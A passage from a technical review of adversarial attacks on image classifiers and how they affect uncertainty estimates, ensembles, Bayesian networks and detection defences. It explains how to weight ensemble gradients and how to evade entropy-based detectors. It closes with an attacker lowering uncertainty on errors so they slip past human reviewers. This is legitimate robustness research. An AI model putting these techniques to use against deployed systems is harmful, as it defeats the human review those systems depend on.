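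An attack that reduces a clean gap of g by s changes the label once s exceeds g, and it pushes the entropy below its clean value once s exceeds 2g. The second threshold is 6 for the image above, but only 1 for an ambiguous image with a clean gap of 0.5. The same attack can therefore raise the entropy of a clearly classified image and lower that of an ambiguous one.

### Attacks that stop and attacks that keep going

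Some attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. DeepFool, for example, approximates the decision boundary as flat, steps towards it, and repeats until the label changes. Because it stops there, the gap is usually just below 0 and the entropy is high. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) can also stop near the boundary, or go past it by a margin the attacker chooses.

PGD instead raises the loss as far as it can within a fixed budget. The loss has no upper limit, and it rises faster once the label has changed. Reducing the gap by a small amount raises the loss by that amount times the probability of the wrong class, which is 0.05 at a gap of +3 and 0.99 at a gap of −5. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so its steps do not get longer, but crossing the boundary does not stop it. FGSM raises the same loss in a single step, which often leaves the image much closer to the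 boundary.

With more than two classes, a high loss does not by itself imply low entropy, because the loss depends only on the correct class's probability, p_y. The entropy also depends on how the rest is divided:

H(p) = h(p_y) + (1 − p_y) H(r)

Here h is the two-class entropy and r is the distribution over the wrong classes, rescaled to sum to one. Suppose an attack on a ten-class network lowers p_y to 0.01. If the other 0.99 all goes to "dog", the entropy is 0.056 nats. If it spreads evenly over the nine wrong classes, the entropy is 2.23 nats, close to the maximum of 2.303. The loss is 4.6 in both cases, so an attacker who cares only about the loss has no reason to prefer either.

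A many-step attack tends to concentrate the probability on one wrong class. The derivative of the loss with respect to a wrong class's logit equals that class's probability, so the gradient gives the most weight to the leading wrong class. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so a small lead can grow. FGSM uses only the gradient at the clean image, where several wrong classes may have similar, very small probabilities. This is only a tendency, because one perturbation moves all the logits at once.

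Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, found the pattern expected from this reasoning. They compared attacks including FGSM, PGD, CW, DeepFool and AutoAttack on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. On all three datasets, attacks that produced a higher loss tended to produce lower entropy, and they cite DeepFool as an example of a weak attack in this sense. When they sorted predictions by entropy, those with low entropy had few errors on clean images, but on images attacked with PGD the error rate was high even where entropy was very low.

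The correlation compares whole attacks, so it rests on few points per dataset and doesn't show what happens from one image to the next. But it does suggest that the lost probability usually moves to one or a few wrong classes, even when there are a hundred classes.

### High entropy under FGSM, and what it was worth

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) reported an early, optimistic result. Its network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, as an EDD student does, but learns from class labels without a teacher. For each class, the network produces non-negative "evidence" eₖ, and the Dirichlet parameter is eₖ + 1. With no evidence for any class, every parameter is 1 and the mean prediction is uniform. The training loss penalises evidence for wrong classes, which pushes the network towards this uniform prediction when it can't classify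 an example.

The experiments used FGSM at a range of perturbation sizes to attack small networks on handwritten digits and on five CIFAR-10 classes, and measured entropy as a share of its maximum. On the digits, a Monte Carlo dropout network kept the highest accuracy but was confident in its errors, while the evidential network assigned very high uncertainty to its errors. The five-class results were similar. The comparison left out the deep ensemble because it, unlike the other networks, had been trained on adversarial examples.

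The result shows that an evidential network can give high entropy when FGSM fools it. It is only weak evidence about stronger attacks, because FGSM's single step may have left the images near the decision boundary. The network's design may also have raised the entropy. It keeps evidence non-negative with a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and passes back no gradient there. An attacker can use the gradient through this function to remove evidence for the correct class, but not to add evidence for a wrong class that has none. Following the gradient would therefore lead towards zero evidence for every class, which is the network's most uncertain output.

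*AEGIS* (2026) also reports high entropy under PGD, averaging 1.45, for the evidential classifier in its detection system. The classifier's entropy was higher on attacked images than on clean ones for every type of attack tested. Results like this could mean that the network is uncertain throughout the region the attacker can reach, or that the attack failed to find the places where the network is confidently wrong.

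Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an example of the second explanation in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another by reinforcement learning, in which the network guesses a class and gets a reward if the guess is right. Under PGD, the ordinary network tended to be confidently wrong, while the reward-trained network had higher entropy, even when it was wrong. The reward-trained network also seemed far more robust, with 56% accuracy compared with 5% for the ordinary network.

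Most of this advantage disappeared under other attacks. Against one of AutoAttack's self-adjusting versions of PGD, the reward-trained network was 16.7% accurate and the ordinary one 15.4%. Perturbations computed on the ordinary network and transferred to the reward-trained one cut its accuracy to 8.3%. The reward-trained network's small and unstable gradients caused this gradient masking, which can make both accuracy and uncertainty look more reliable than they are. High entropy under one attack is therefore weak evidence of reliable uncertainty unless stronger attacks and transferred attacks give the same result.

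### One attacked network in an ensemble of ten

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) compared FGSM and PGD on the same networks in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*. They trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on each of four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and attacked only one network in each ensemble. PGD had a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm, and FGSM used the same ε. They attacked test images that this network classified correctly, kept the attacked versions that it misclassified, and measured how well various kinds of uncertainty separated these from the originals.

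Under FGSM, the attacked network's entropy rose, and the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction rose more clearly. Total and aleatoric uncertainty, calculated over the whole ensemble, detected the attack best, and epistemic uncertainty did worse.

PGD reversed much of this. The attacked network's entropy fell, so detecting attacks by high entropy was worse than guessing. The entropy of the average prediction still rose, but only slightly. Epistemic uncertainty was now the best signal for detecting attacks.

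A two-class example shows how these changes can happen together. Suppose all ten members give the correct class a probability of 0.95 on the clean image. PGD lowers this probability to 0.01 for the attacked member and to 0.90 for the other nine, which the attack affects only by transfer.

| | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the attacked network | 0.199 | 0.056 |
| Total uncertainty of the ensemble | 0.199 | 0.485 |
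| Aleatoric part | 0.199 | 0.298 |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.187 |

The attacked network is now more confident than before, but it disagrees with the others, and the disagreement gives the attack away.

Schweighofer and colleagues also tried the opposite rule for PGD, treating low uncertainty as the sign of an attack. Under this rule, the attacked network's own entropy was the best detector. They warn that this isn't a defence, because it relies on knowing that the attack makes the network overconfident. An attacker could remove the signal by adding a constraint that keeps the entropy close to its value on the clean input.

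Two features of the design affect how far the results generalize. First, images near the decision boundary are the easiest to fool, so the attacked set may contain many images that were already uncertain, especially under the weaker FGSM. Some of the apparent detection could come from this selection and not from the perturbation. Second, the attack targeted only one of the ten networks directly. Schweighofer and colleagues expect similar results from attacking the average prediction, because perturbations transfer well between similar networks. This seems doubtful for PGD, since the drop in entropy appeared in the network whose gradients the attack had used, and an attack on the average would use the gradients of all ten.

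An attacker with access to a distilled student's weights can run PGD on it directly. The student is then like the attacked network, but with no untouched members to disagree with it. If the attacker has access to only one member of the teacher ensemble, the student is more like one of the other nine, and its entropy may well rise.

### Falling entropy in CLIP

The clearest evidence that strong attacks can lower entropy comes from CLIP, a much larger model. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions, and it classifies an image by comparing it with a short text description of each class, so it can work on datasets it was never trained to classify. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested it on 16 such datasets, from pets and cars to satellite images, in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*. They used PGD, CW and AutoAttack with 100 steps and a budget of only 1/255.

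CLIP's average accuracy was 64% on clean images and fell below 6% under each attack. Under all three attacks, entropy also fell on most of the datasets. The attacks are less varied than you would expect from their names. The study's version of AutoAttack runs two self-adjusting forms of PGD and omits FAB and Square Attack. CW worked within a fixed budget here and presumably went well past the decision boundary, since entropy fell.

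Several features of CLIP make a fall in entropy more likely. It calculates each logit by dividing a similarity score, which lies between −1 and 1, by a temperature that can be as low as 0.01. At that temperature, a change of 0.03 in the score moves the logit by 3, so a barely visible perturbation can greatly change the gap between logits. CLIP also got about a third of the clean images wrong. Attacking an image that is already misclassified pushes it further from the decision boundary, which lowers the entropy without any rise first. Finally, CLIP is often unsure about clean images, so its entropy can fall further than that of a CIFAR-10 classifier whose clean entropy is already close to zero.

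The study therefore doesn't show that entropy will fall by a similar amount in a small distilled classifier, but it does show that the effect isn't limited to one dataset. Together with the PGD results for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, this makes overconfidence the expected outcome when a strong attack succeeds against an undefended network.

### Rising variance on a landmine image

A small study seems to contradict this. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 to sort simulated images of explosives into four classes. They ran it 100 times on each test image with Monte Carlo dropout and measured uncertainty as the variance across the runs.

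The reported results under attack cover one image of a grenade, which had an uncertainty of 0.222 when clean. Under PGD, the network classified it as a landmine, and the uncertainty rose to 2.454 at a budget of 0.02 and 5.614 at 0.03. Under FGSM, the network classified it as a projectile, with uncertainties of 0.278, 0.434 and 0.555 at budgets of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. PGD, the stronger attack, produced much higher uncertainty than FGSM, the opposite of what happened to CLIP's entropy.

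The two studies probably measured different things. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25, and the variances of all four class probabilities can't add up to more than 0.75. Values of 2.454 and 5.614 must come from something else, most probably the logits.

The variance of a logit can rise while the prediction becomes more confident. In this network, dropout acts only on the features that feed the last layer. If r is the dropout rate, hⱼ is the value of feature j and wₖⱼ is its weight for class k, then with the usual scaling, the variance is:

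Var(zₖ) = r/(1 − r) · Σⱼ wₖⱼ² hⱼ²

If an attack doubles every feature value, the variance quadruples. The average gap between two logits doubles, ignoring the constant terms in the last layer, which makes the softmax more confident. Suppose the gap averages −10 across the runs, with a variance of 5.6. Even a run two standard deviations closer to the boundary has a gap of about −5.3 and an entropy of only 0.03 nats. Nearly every run then gives the same wrong answer with high confidence, although the reported variance is large.

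Variance can therefore rise on this image while entropy falls. Logit variance might still be a useful warning, but one image isn't enough to establish that. The study also includes a noisy training image that the network classified correctly with an uncertainty of 0.839, higher than any of the three FGSM results. A threshold low enough to catch those attacks would also have rejected this correct answer. Lekhak and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say that variance may not rise in the same way under other attacks.

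### High total uncertainty as an alarm

High total uncertainty can reveal attacks that end near the decision boundary, such as DeepFool and many FGSM attacks. It is a poor way to detect PGD and similar attacks on the network that reports the uncertainty, because they often end in confident errors.

In the two-class example, suppose the system abstains when entropy is above 0.5 nats, which requires a gap between about −1.4 and +1.4. If an image has a clean gap of +3, the system abstains when the attack lowers the gap by between 1.6 and 4.4. For reductions between 1.6 and 3, the label is still correct, so abstaining detects tampering but not an error. Beyond 4.4, the label is wrong and the system does not abstain. Over that range, a larger attack budget makes the attack harder to detect.

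Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem, because an attacker who stops at a gap of −3 changes the label but leaves the entropy at its original 0.19 nats. No detector based on entropy alone can distinguish that image from the original. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), detectors that seem to work against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them, so a convincing test has to include an attack designed against the detector. Some attacks also target the uncertainty itself.

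The reasoning about the logit gap applies directly to ED and EDD students, because both calculate total uncertainty from a softmax of their logits. An EDD student's epistemic uncertainty also depends on its concentration, which a label attack may raise or lower.

A CED student's total uncertainty also depends on the widths of its intervals. Suppose that after an attack, the student gives the correct class a probability of 0.01. If the intervals have zero width, the total uncertainty is 0.056 nats. If each has a width of 0.8 before cutting off values below 0 or above 1, and β′ is 0.5, the correct class's probability could be as high as 0.41 and the total uncertainty is 0.68 nats. A label attack that uses only the predicted probabilities isn't designed to change the widths, so whether they grow enough to reveal the error depends on how the student learned to set widths for images unlike those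 it was trained on.

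## Are ensembles harder to attack than a single network?

Ensembles resist small perturbations somewhat better than their individual members do, and they often resist perturbations computed on other networks. But an attacker who knows every member can usually defeat a plain ensemble at the standard perturbation budgets. Distilling an ensemble into a student with a single set of weights might lose some protection, depending on how much the ensemble had.

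### Reasons to expect robustness

Ensemble members make different mistakes, so a majority vote can cancel them out. Suppose a perturbation fools each member with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A majority vote of 11 members is then wrong 8% of the time. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves bounds of this kind for models that fit the data about equally well, and extends them to weakly correlated failures. However, voting makes things worse if the perturbation fools each member more than half the time; at a probability of 0.7, the vote is wrong 92% of the time.

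Averaging also smooths the decision boundary, because each member's boundary has its own irregularities. For a small perturbation, this is a matter of how well the members' gradients line up. Suppose the ensemble averages logits, the gradient of each member's logit gap has length G, and the cosine of the angle between any two gradients is c. The gradient of the average then has length

G √((1 + (M − 1)c) / M)

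With ten members and unrelated gradients (c = 0), the length is 0.32G, so an attacker with a Euclidean budget needs a perturbation about three times as large as for a single network to change the gap by the same amount. With c = 0.5, the length is 0.74G, and the perturbation needs to be about 35% larger than for a single network. Adding members can't reduce the length below √c · G, which is 0.71G when c = 0.5.

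Bayesian neural networks average over the whole posterior instead of a few trained networks. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) prove that the gradients cancel completely in a certain limit. Real images fill only a thin slice, called the data manifold, of the space of possible pixel values. Training data determine a network's output on the manifold but not how the output changes when an image moves off it.

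As a toy example, suppose images have two pixel values and the second is always 0 in real images. A network of the form h(x₁) + a·x₂ then gives the same output on real images whatever the value of a. An attacker can exploit any single network with a large a by changing x₂. But if the posterior gives a and −a equal weight, changing x₂ has no effect on the average of the networks, even though each one is vulnerable on its own.

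The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, unlimited data, an average over the exact posterior and a flat manifold. A deep ensemble of five networks meets none of these conditions. The result also concerns gradients at points on the manifold, while PGD usually starts from a random point slightly off it. Bortolussi and colleagues supported the theory with experiments on small images, in which Bayesian networks stayed accurate under attack, but re-testing did not confirm those results, as described below.

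### Shared weaknesses

An attacker searches for a perturbation that fools many ensemble members at once, so the members' failures are correlated. The voting argument ignores this correlation because it treats the perturbation as fixed in advance. Perturbations that fool many members clearly exist, because attacks commonly transfer between separately trained networks. Transfer would be rare if the members' gradients pointed in unrelated directions off the manifold, which suggests that real ensembles are far from the limit in which gradients cancel.

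*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a pool of models shares its weaknesses. Its score is the smallest number of perturbed versions of an image that together fool a chosen share of the pool, divided by the number of models in the pool. If the chosen share is 85% of 20 models, the score is 0.05 when one perturbation fools 17 of them and 0.85 when each of the 17 needs its own.

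They trained three pools of models on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The models in the least diverse pool differed only in their random starting weights. The middle pool also varied the training data and settings, and the most diverse pool varied the architecture as well. Covering the most diverse pool took substantially more distinct perturbations than covering the others at a budget of 0.05, and this pool kept an advantage at larger budgets. A standard deep ensemble most resembles the least diverse pool. When 20 varied networks all trained further on one teacher's labels, fewer perturbations covered the pool, although each network was hardly easier to attack by itself.

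The score is an imperfect guide to how hard an ensemble is to attack. All members classify the same image, so an attacker can't use a different perturbation for each group of members. The attack's success depends on how many members a single perturbation fools and how confident their wrong predictions are.

### How to attack an average

An ensemble can look robust because the attacker combined the members' gradients badly. Write pₘ for member m's probability for the true class, Lₘ = −log pₘ for its loss, and p̄ for the mean of these probabilities. The ensemble predicts with the mean, so the attacker should raise −log p̄. Since ∇pₘ = −pₘ∇Lₘ, the gradient is

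∇(−log p̄) = Σₘ wₘ ∇Lₘ, with wₘ = pₘ / Σⱼ pⱼ

An attack on the ensemble's averaged prediction should weight each member's loss gradient in proportion to the probability that member still gives the true class. A common mistake is to weight the gradients equally, which raises the average of the members' losses instead of the loss of the averaged prediction.

With two classes, ∇Lₘ is −(1 − pₘ) times the gradient of the member's logit gap. The correct attack therefore pushes on each gap in proportion to pₘ(1 − pₘ), and the mistaken one in proportion to 1 − pₘ. Suppose one member gives the true class 0.9 and the other gives it 0.01:

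| Member | True-class probability | Share of effort, loss of the mean | Share of effort, mean of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet fooled | 0.9 | 90% | 9% |
| Already fooled | 0.01 | 10% | 91% |

Suppose one member of a two-member ensemble has been fooled and gives the correct class a probability of 0.01, while the other still gives it 0.9. The mistaken attack, which maximizes the average of the members' losses, puts nine-tenths of its effort into the fooled member, where there is almost nothing to gain. Lowering that member's probability from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises the average loss from 2.36 to 6.96, but lowers the mean probability only from 0.455 to 0.450. Lowering the other member's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 instead would lower the mean to 0.255.

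This two-member ensemble is already narrowly wrong. The wasted effort matters more when the ensemble is still right. For example, three members might give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, for a mean of 0.60. The mistaken attack then puts 83% of its effort into the one member it has already fooled, and may run out of budget before it changes the ensemble's answer.

For targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong class, the advice reverses. The attacker now lowers the loss for the target class. If two members give that class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the first is already fooled, but the gradient of the loss of the mean puts 90% of its weight on that member. Averaging the losses instead puts 91% on the second member. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that averaging the losses worked better for targeted attacks at a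 given number of steps. The reason it gives is based on Jensen's inequality, by which the average loss is never below the loss of the average. Lowering the average loss therefore forces the ensemble's loss down, but raising it need not force the ensemble's loss up.

Even the correct gradient can fail when members are very confident. If two members' probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.01, pₘ(1 − pₘ) is so small for the first that the second gets 99% of the weight. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) therefore also tests its ensembles with an attack that skips the softmax and uses the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit. *TREND* (2020) reports that one member's gradient often dominates the average, especially at small budgets. One of its remedies is to average only the signs of the members' gradients, so that each member counts equally at each pixel.

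*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) points out that an attacker can fool the ensemble's average without fooling every member. In the two-member example, this changes the label but leaves a total uncertainty of 0.689 nats, of which 0.50 are epistemic, and that is a strong warning. If the attack continues until both members give the true class a probability of 0.01, the total drops to 0.056 nats and the epistemic part to zero.

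### Re-testing the claims about Bayesian networks

Feng and colleagues examined the code behind several claims that Bayesian networks are naturally robust, and found errors in all of it. Among the claims were the experiments of Bortolussi and colleagues, which had also appeared in a 2020 paper by Carbone and colleagues. These used two ways of approximating the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples that become exact in the long run, but it is too slow for large networks. Variational inference is faster and fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 in the maximum norm, the original and corrected accuracies were as follows (in %):

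| Network | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0 | 11.62 | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| Variational inference | 93.6 | 51.45 | 93.8 | 0.07 |

One of the three errors that weakened the original attacks was that the code averaged the gradients of the sampled networks instead of taking the gradient of the loss on their average prediction.

The code also applied the softmax twice. A Bayesian network averages probabilities, so its output has already been through a softmax, but standard attack software takes logits as input and applies another. With ten classes, the second softmax reduces a probability of 1 to 0.23. The loss then stays between 1.46 and 2.46 however wrong the network is, whereas the ordinary loss has no upper limit.

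Finally, the logits were so large that rounding made the gradients zero. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the logit gap exceeds about 17. The factor 1 − p in the gradient is then exactly 0, so the attack doesn't change the image. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while computing the perturbations, then tested them on the original network. The zero gradients were an accidental case of gradient masking, but they looked just like the cancellation the theory predicts.

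The other two claims also failed after their code was corrected. Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that the epistemic uncertainty of a Monte Carlo dropout network could detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. Their code also used a double softmax, and it let statistics from each batch of test images leak into the predictions. It also clipped the noisy comparison images to the range from 0 to 1, although their pixel values ran from 0 to 255. After corrections, detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. Jiaru Zhang and colleagues proposed a training penalty in 2021, but the original code attacked only one randomly sampled network. Correcting the attack reduced accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3 from 3.64% to 0.04%.

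Feng and colleagues then trained their own Bayesian networks and attacked the loss of the average, using ten sampled networks at each of 40 PGD steps. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (in %). The last column is the average accuracy on a test set of half clean and half attacked images as the system rejects more and more of them, starting with those with the highest total uncertainty. If the network is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one, random rejection gives 50%, a perfect uncertainty ranking gives 87.5%, and the worst ranking gives 12.5%.

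| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Selective accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.12 | 26.45 | 4.23 | 22.85 |
| Variational inference on weights | 94.75 | 37.17 | 5.25 | 19.78 |
| Variational inference on functions | 93.48 | 43.85 | 5.18 | 20.82 |
| Single ordinary network | 93.46 | 23.95 | 4.74 | – |

Under FGSM, all three Bayesian networks look more robust than the ordinary one, and the best is nearly twice as accurate. Under PGD, the differences almost vanish. Rejecting uncertain inputs also does more harm than good, because the system tends to reject clean images and keep attacked ones, even though the attack targeted only the label. PGD causes similarly confident errors in single networks.

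HMC on MNIST was a partial exception. PGD cut its accuracy to 0.57%, slightly below the 1.10% of an ordinary network, but its selective accuracy was 63.16%, compared with 38.79% for the next best method. Its selective accuracy stayed above chance, at 60.16%, when the attacker also tried to lower the uncertainty. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, HMC's selective accuracy fell just below chance, to 47.73%. So a good approximation of the posterior may preserve some useful disagreement even when the predicted label is wrong. The HMC networks had only about 100,000 weights, and no one knows whether the effect would persist in larger ones.

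Feng and colleagues note that the infinite-data theory doesn't seem to support the robustness reported in the experiments, but they don't dispute the theory itself. They also didn't test deep ensembles, whose members come from separate training runs and may differ more than samples from a variational approximation.

### Plain ensembles and ensembles trained to differ

Few studies use strong attacks against all members of a plain deep ensemble at once. One of the clearest tests is a side experiment in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). They fine-tuned ten copies of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with the two self-adjusting versions of PGD from AutoAttack. The ensemble was more robust than the individual networks at every perturbation budget, whether they combined the members by the mean or the median of their logits. But its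 accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew, reaching about 0% at 8/255. The shared starting point probably made these members more alike than those of an ordinary deep ensemble, so the test may understate a plain ensemble's robustness.

How the ensemble combines its members also matters. Fort and Lakshminarayanan warn that an attacker can defeat an average of logits by concentrating on one member. If nine members have a logit gap of +2 in favor of the correct class and the tenth has a gap of −20, the mean gap is −0.2 and the ensemble is wrong. Averaging probabilities limits the damage, since one of ten members can lower the mean by at most 0.1. In the same example, the mean probability of the correct class is 0.79.

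*Multi-attacks* (2023) gives further evidence that larger ensembles are slightly harder to attack. It searched for a single perturbation that would change the labels an ensemble gave to many CIFAR-10 images at once, testing ensembles of up to ten small networks with different starting weights. The larger the ensemble, the fewer images one perturbation could attack. An ordinary attack is easier because it can use a different perturbation for each image, so this result shows a trend but doesn't measure how much protection a larger ensemble gives.

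A natural way to reduce shared weaknesses is to train the members to differ. *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes several such methods. Adaptive Diversity Promoting (ADP) encourages members to disagree about the wrong classes while still agreeing on the right one. GAL tries to reduce the overlap between the perturbations that fool different members. TRS pushes the members' gradients towards right angles to each other, which corresponds to c = 0 in the formula above, and also makes the members smoother. DVERGE isolates the fragile features that each member relies on and uses them to make the members' vulnerabilities differ.

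Bui, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-Aware Agnostic Ensemble of Sharpness Minimizers*, trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. Their method, DASH, favors weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss, and also pushes the members' predictions for wrong classes apart. Its accuracy was 65.53% at a budget of 1/255 and 42.23% at 2/255, compared with 61.28% and 27.61% for a similar method without the diversity term. DASH beat ordinary training by only about three points. With five smaller networks, two kinds of sparse ensemble did better than DASH at 2/255 and above. Bui and colleagues say they chose a weak attack because none of the methods was designed for robustness. At 2/255, a quarter of the standard budget, the best three-network ensemble still lost more than half its accuracy.

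An ensemble of robust networks is not necessarily robust. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) studied the effect of limiting each network's Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which its output can change with its input. Lowering this constant made each member more robust but also made the members more alike, so more attacks transferred between them and combining them helped less. In the formula, G fell while c rose.

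In another approach, based on error-correcting codes, each ensemble member learns to separate a different grouping of the classes, and the system picks the class whose code best fits the members' answers. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) found these ensembles more robust than regular ones under adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Adding adversarial training improved the results further. The paper also notes that most other ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

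### A claim of strong robustness, and its re-evaluation

*Ensemble everything everywhere* mainly describes a more elaborate defence, which gives one network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and combines predictions from the network's intermediate layers as if they were ensemble members. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on the final layer leaves most earlier layers' predictions intact. They introduced a rule for combining the predictions, called CrossMax, which stops any single predictor from dominating. It subtracts each predictor's highest logit from all its logits, subtracts each class's highest score across predictors, then takes the median or third-highest score for each class.

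The strongest version without adversarial training combined three of these self-ensembles. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it was about 72% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 48% accurate on CIFAR-100, where it beat the best existing defence by about five points. Adding light adversarial training raised its accuracy to about 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained a single self-ensemble with the released code and built a stronger attack in stages. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images (in %):

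| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| + perturbations computed without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| + gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| + more steps and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a version with a plain mean in place of CrossMax, then transferring the adversarial inputs to the original model. CrossMax had made the loss hard to maximize but had not removed the adversarial inputs. This is gradient masking again, and this time AutoAttack missed it. A separate check by Zhang and colleagues supported this. They altered the classifier so that every test image was sure to have an adversarial input nearby, and the original attack found one in only 60% of cases.

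The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced this result to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the perturbation budget to the previous round's output instead of the original image, so perturbations could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues credit Fort with finding the bug, and the table gives the corrected results.

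Fort's own attack, which stayed within the budget, left a stronger version of the model with over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a figure he calls preliminary. The two results are compatible, since they concern different models and attacks, and both are far below 48%. Fort also argues that some successful perturbations changed what people saw. A lecture audience shown two attacked images and a short list of classes mostly chose the same wrong labels as the model. If this is common, some of the errors counted in robust accuracy at 8/255 are reasonable answers, but two images are too few to tell how often it happens.

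### Attackers who do not know the members

The results above assume that the attacker knows every member. An attacker without this access has to compute perturbations on substitute networks, and diversity among the ensemble's members is more useful in that case. The 2025 thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* introduces LOTOS, a training method that makes members differ more while keeping their Lipschitz constants low. LOTOS reduced the transfer of attacks between members and made the ensemble more robust to black-box attacks.

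Resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence of resistance to the other. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested four highly robust networks on which AutoAttack succeeded 26% to 28% of the time. MI-FGSM, which computes perturbations on a substitute network, succeeded less than 1% of the time. Testing with MI-FGSM alone would have made these networks look almost impossible to fool.

Defences can also rank differently against AutoAttack and black-box attacks. In RobustBlack, the defence that best withstood AutoAttack was an ensemble of one robust and one standard network. It did worse than the other top defences against black-box attacks, probably because the attackers' substitute models resembled its standard member. Adding a member can thus help an attacker who has a similar model, even if they know nothing else about the system.

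Attackers can use ensembles too, by searching for a perturbation that fools several substitute networks in the hope that it will also fool the target. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) ranks attacking the substitutes in turn above averaging their logits, and ranks averaging their losses last. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that defences trained for similar robustness tend to have similar weaknesses, so perturbations computed on one can fool others without any queries to them. Keeping an ensemble's weights secret is therefore weak protection if an attacker can train a similar network.

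## Can an attacker change the uncertainty and leave the label alone?

Yes, and it usually takes a smaller perturbation than changing the label does. In the earlier two-class example, the system abstains once an attack lowers the logit gap below about +1.4, well before the label changes at 0. An attacker can also reduce the uncertainty of a wrong answer. The system abstains on a misclassified image with a gap of −1, but accepts the wrong label if an attack pushes the gap just below −1.4.

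Both attacks leave every label as it was. Anyone who monitors only accuracy will see the same number before and after.

### The objective and the constraint

Write U(x) for the reported uncertainty and pₖ(x) for the probability of class k. The attacker's problem is:

maximise or minimise U(x + δ)

subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and argmaxₖ pₖ(x + δ) = argmaxₖ pₖ(x)

The second constraint keeps the predicted class the same, whether it is right or wrong. Attackers usually enforce it by checking the label after a step and shrinking or rejecting any step that changes it. The constraint hardly limits the entropy. With K classes, the predicted class can lead with a probability just above 1/K, which allows entropy close to the maximum, and the attacker can also push the entropy towards zero.

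In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) proposed uncertainty attacks on networks with Dirichlet outputs, including an EDD student. These attacks did not have to leave the label unchanged. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) sorted such attacks by the harm they do. An overconfidence attack lowers U and threatens the system's integrity, because people trust predictions they should question. An underconfidence attack raises U and threatens the system's availability. For example, a doctor who gives extra time to uncertain scans would have to give it to every scan.

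An attacker can also raise uncertainty on correct predictions and lower it on wrong ones. This does the most damage to selective classification, but the attacker has to know which predictions are wrong. A second, accurate model may identify them well enough. Someone who submits their own case, such as a fraudster, already knows its true label.

### A review queue under attack

Suppose a system labels 10,000 images a day and gets 95% of them right. It sends every image above an entropy threshold to human reviewers, who correct any error they see. On a normal day, 1,000 images go to the reviewers, including 400 of the 500 errors.

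One attacker raises the uncertainty of half the 8,900 correct predictions that the system would have accepted. Another lowers the uncertainty of the 400 errors that would have gone to review.

| | No attack | Correct predictions made doubtful | Errors made certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images sent to reviewers | 1,000 | 5,450 | 600 |
| Errors among them | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Images accepted automatically | 9,000 | 4,550 | 9,400 |
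| Errors accepted | 100 | 100 | 500 |
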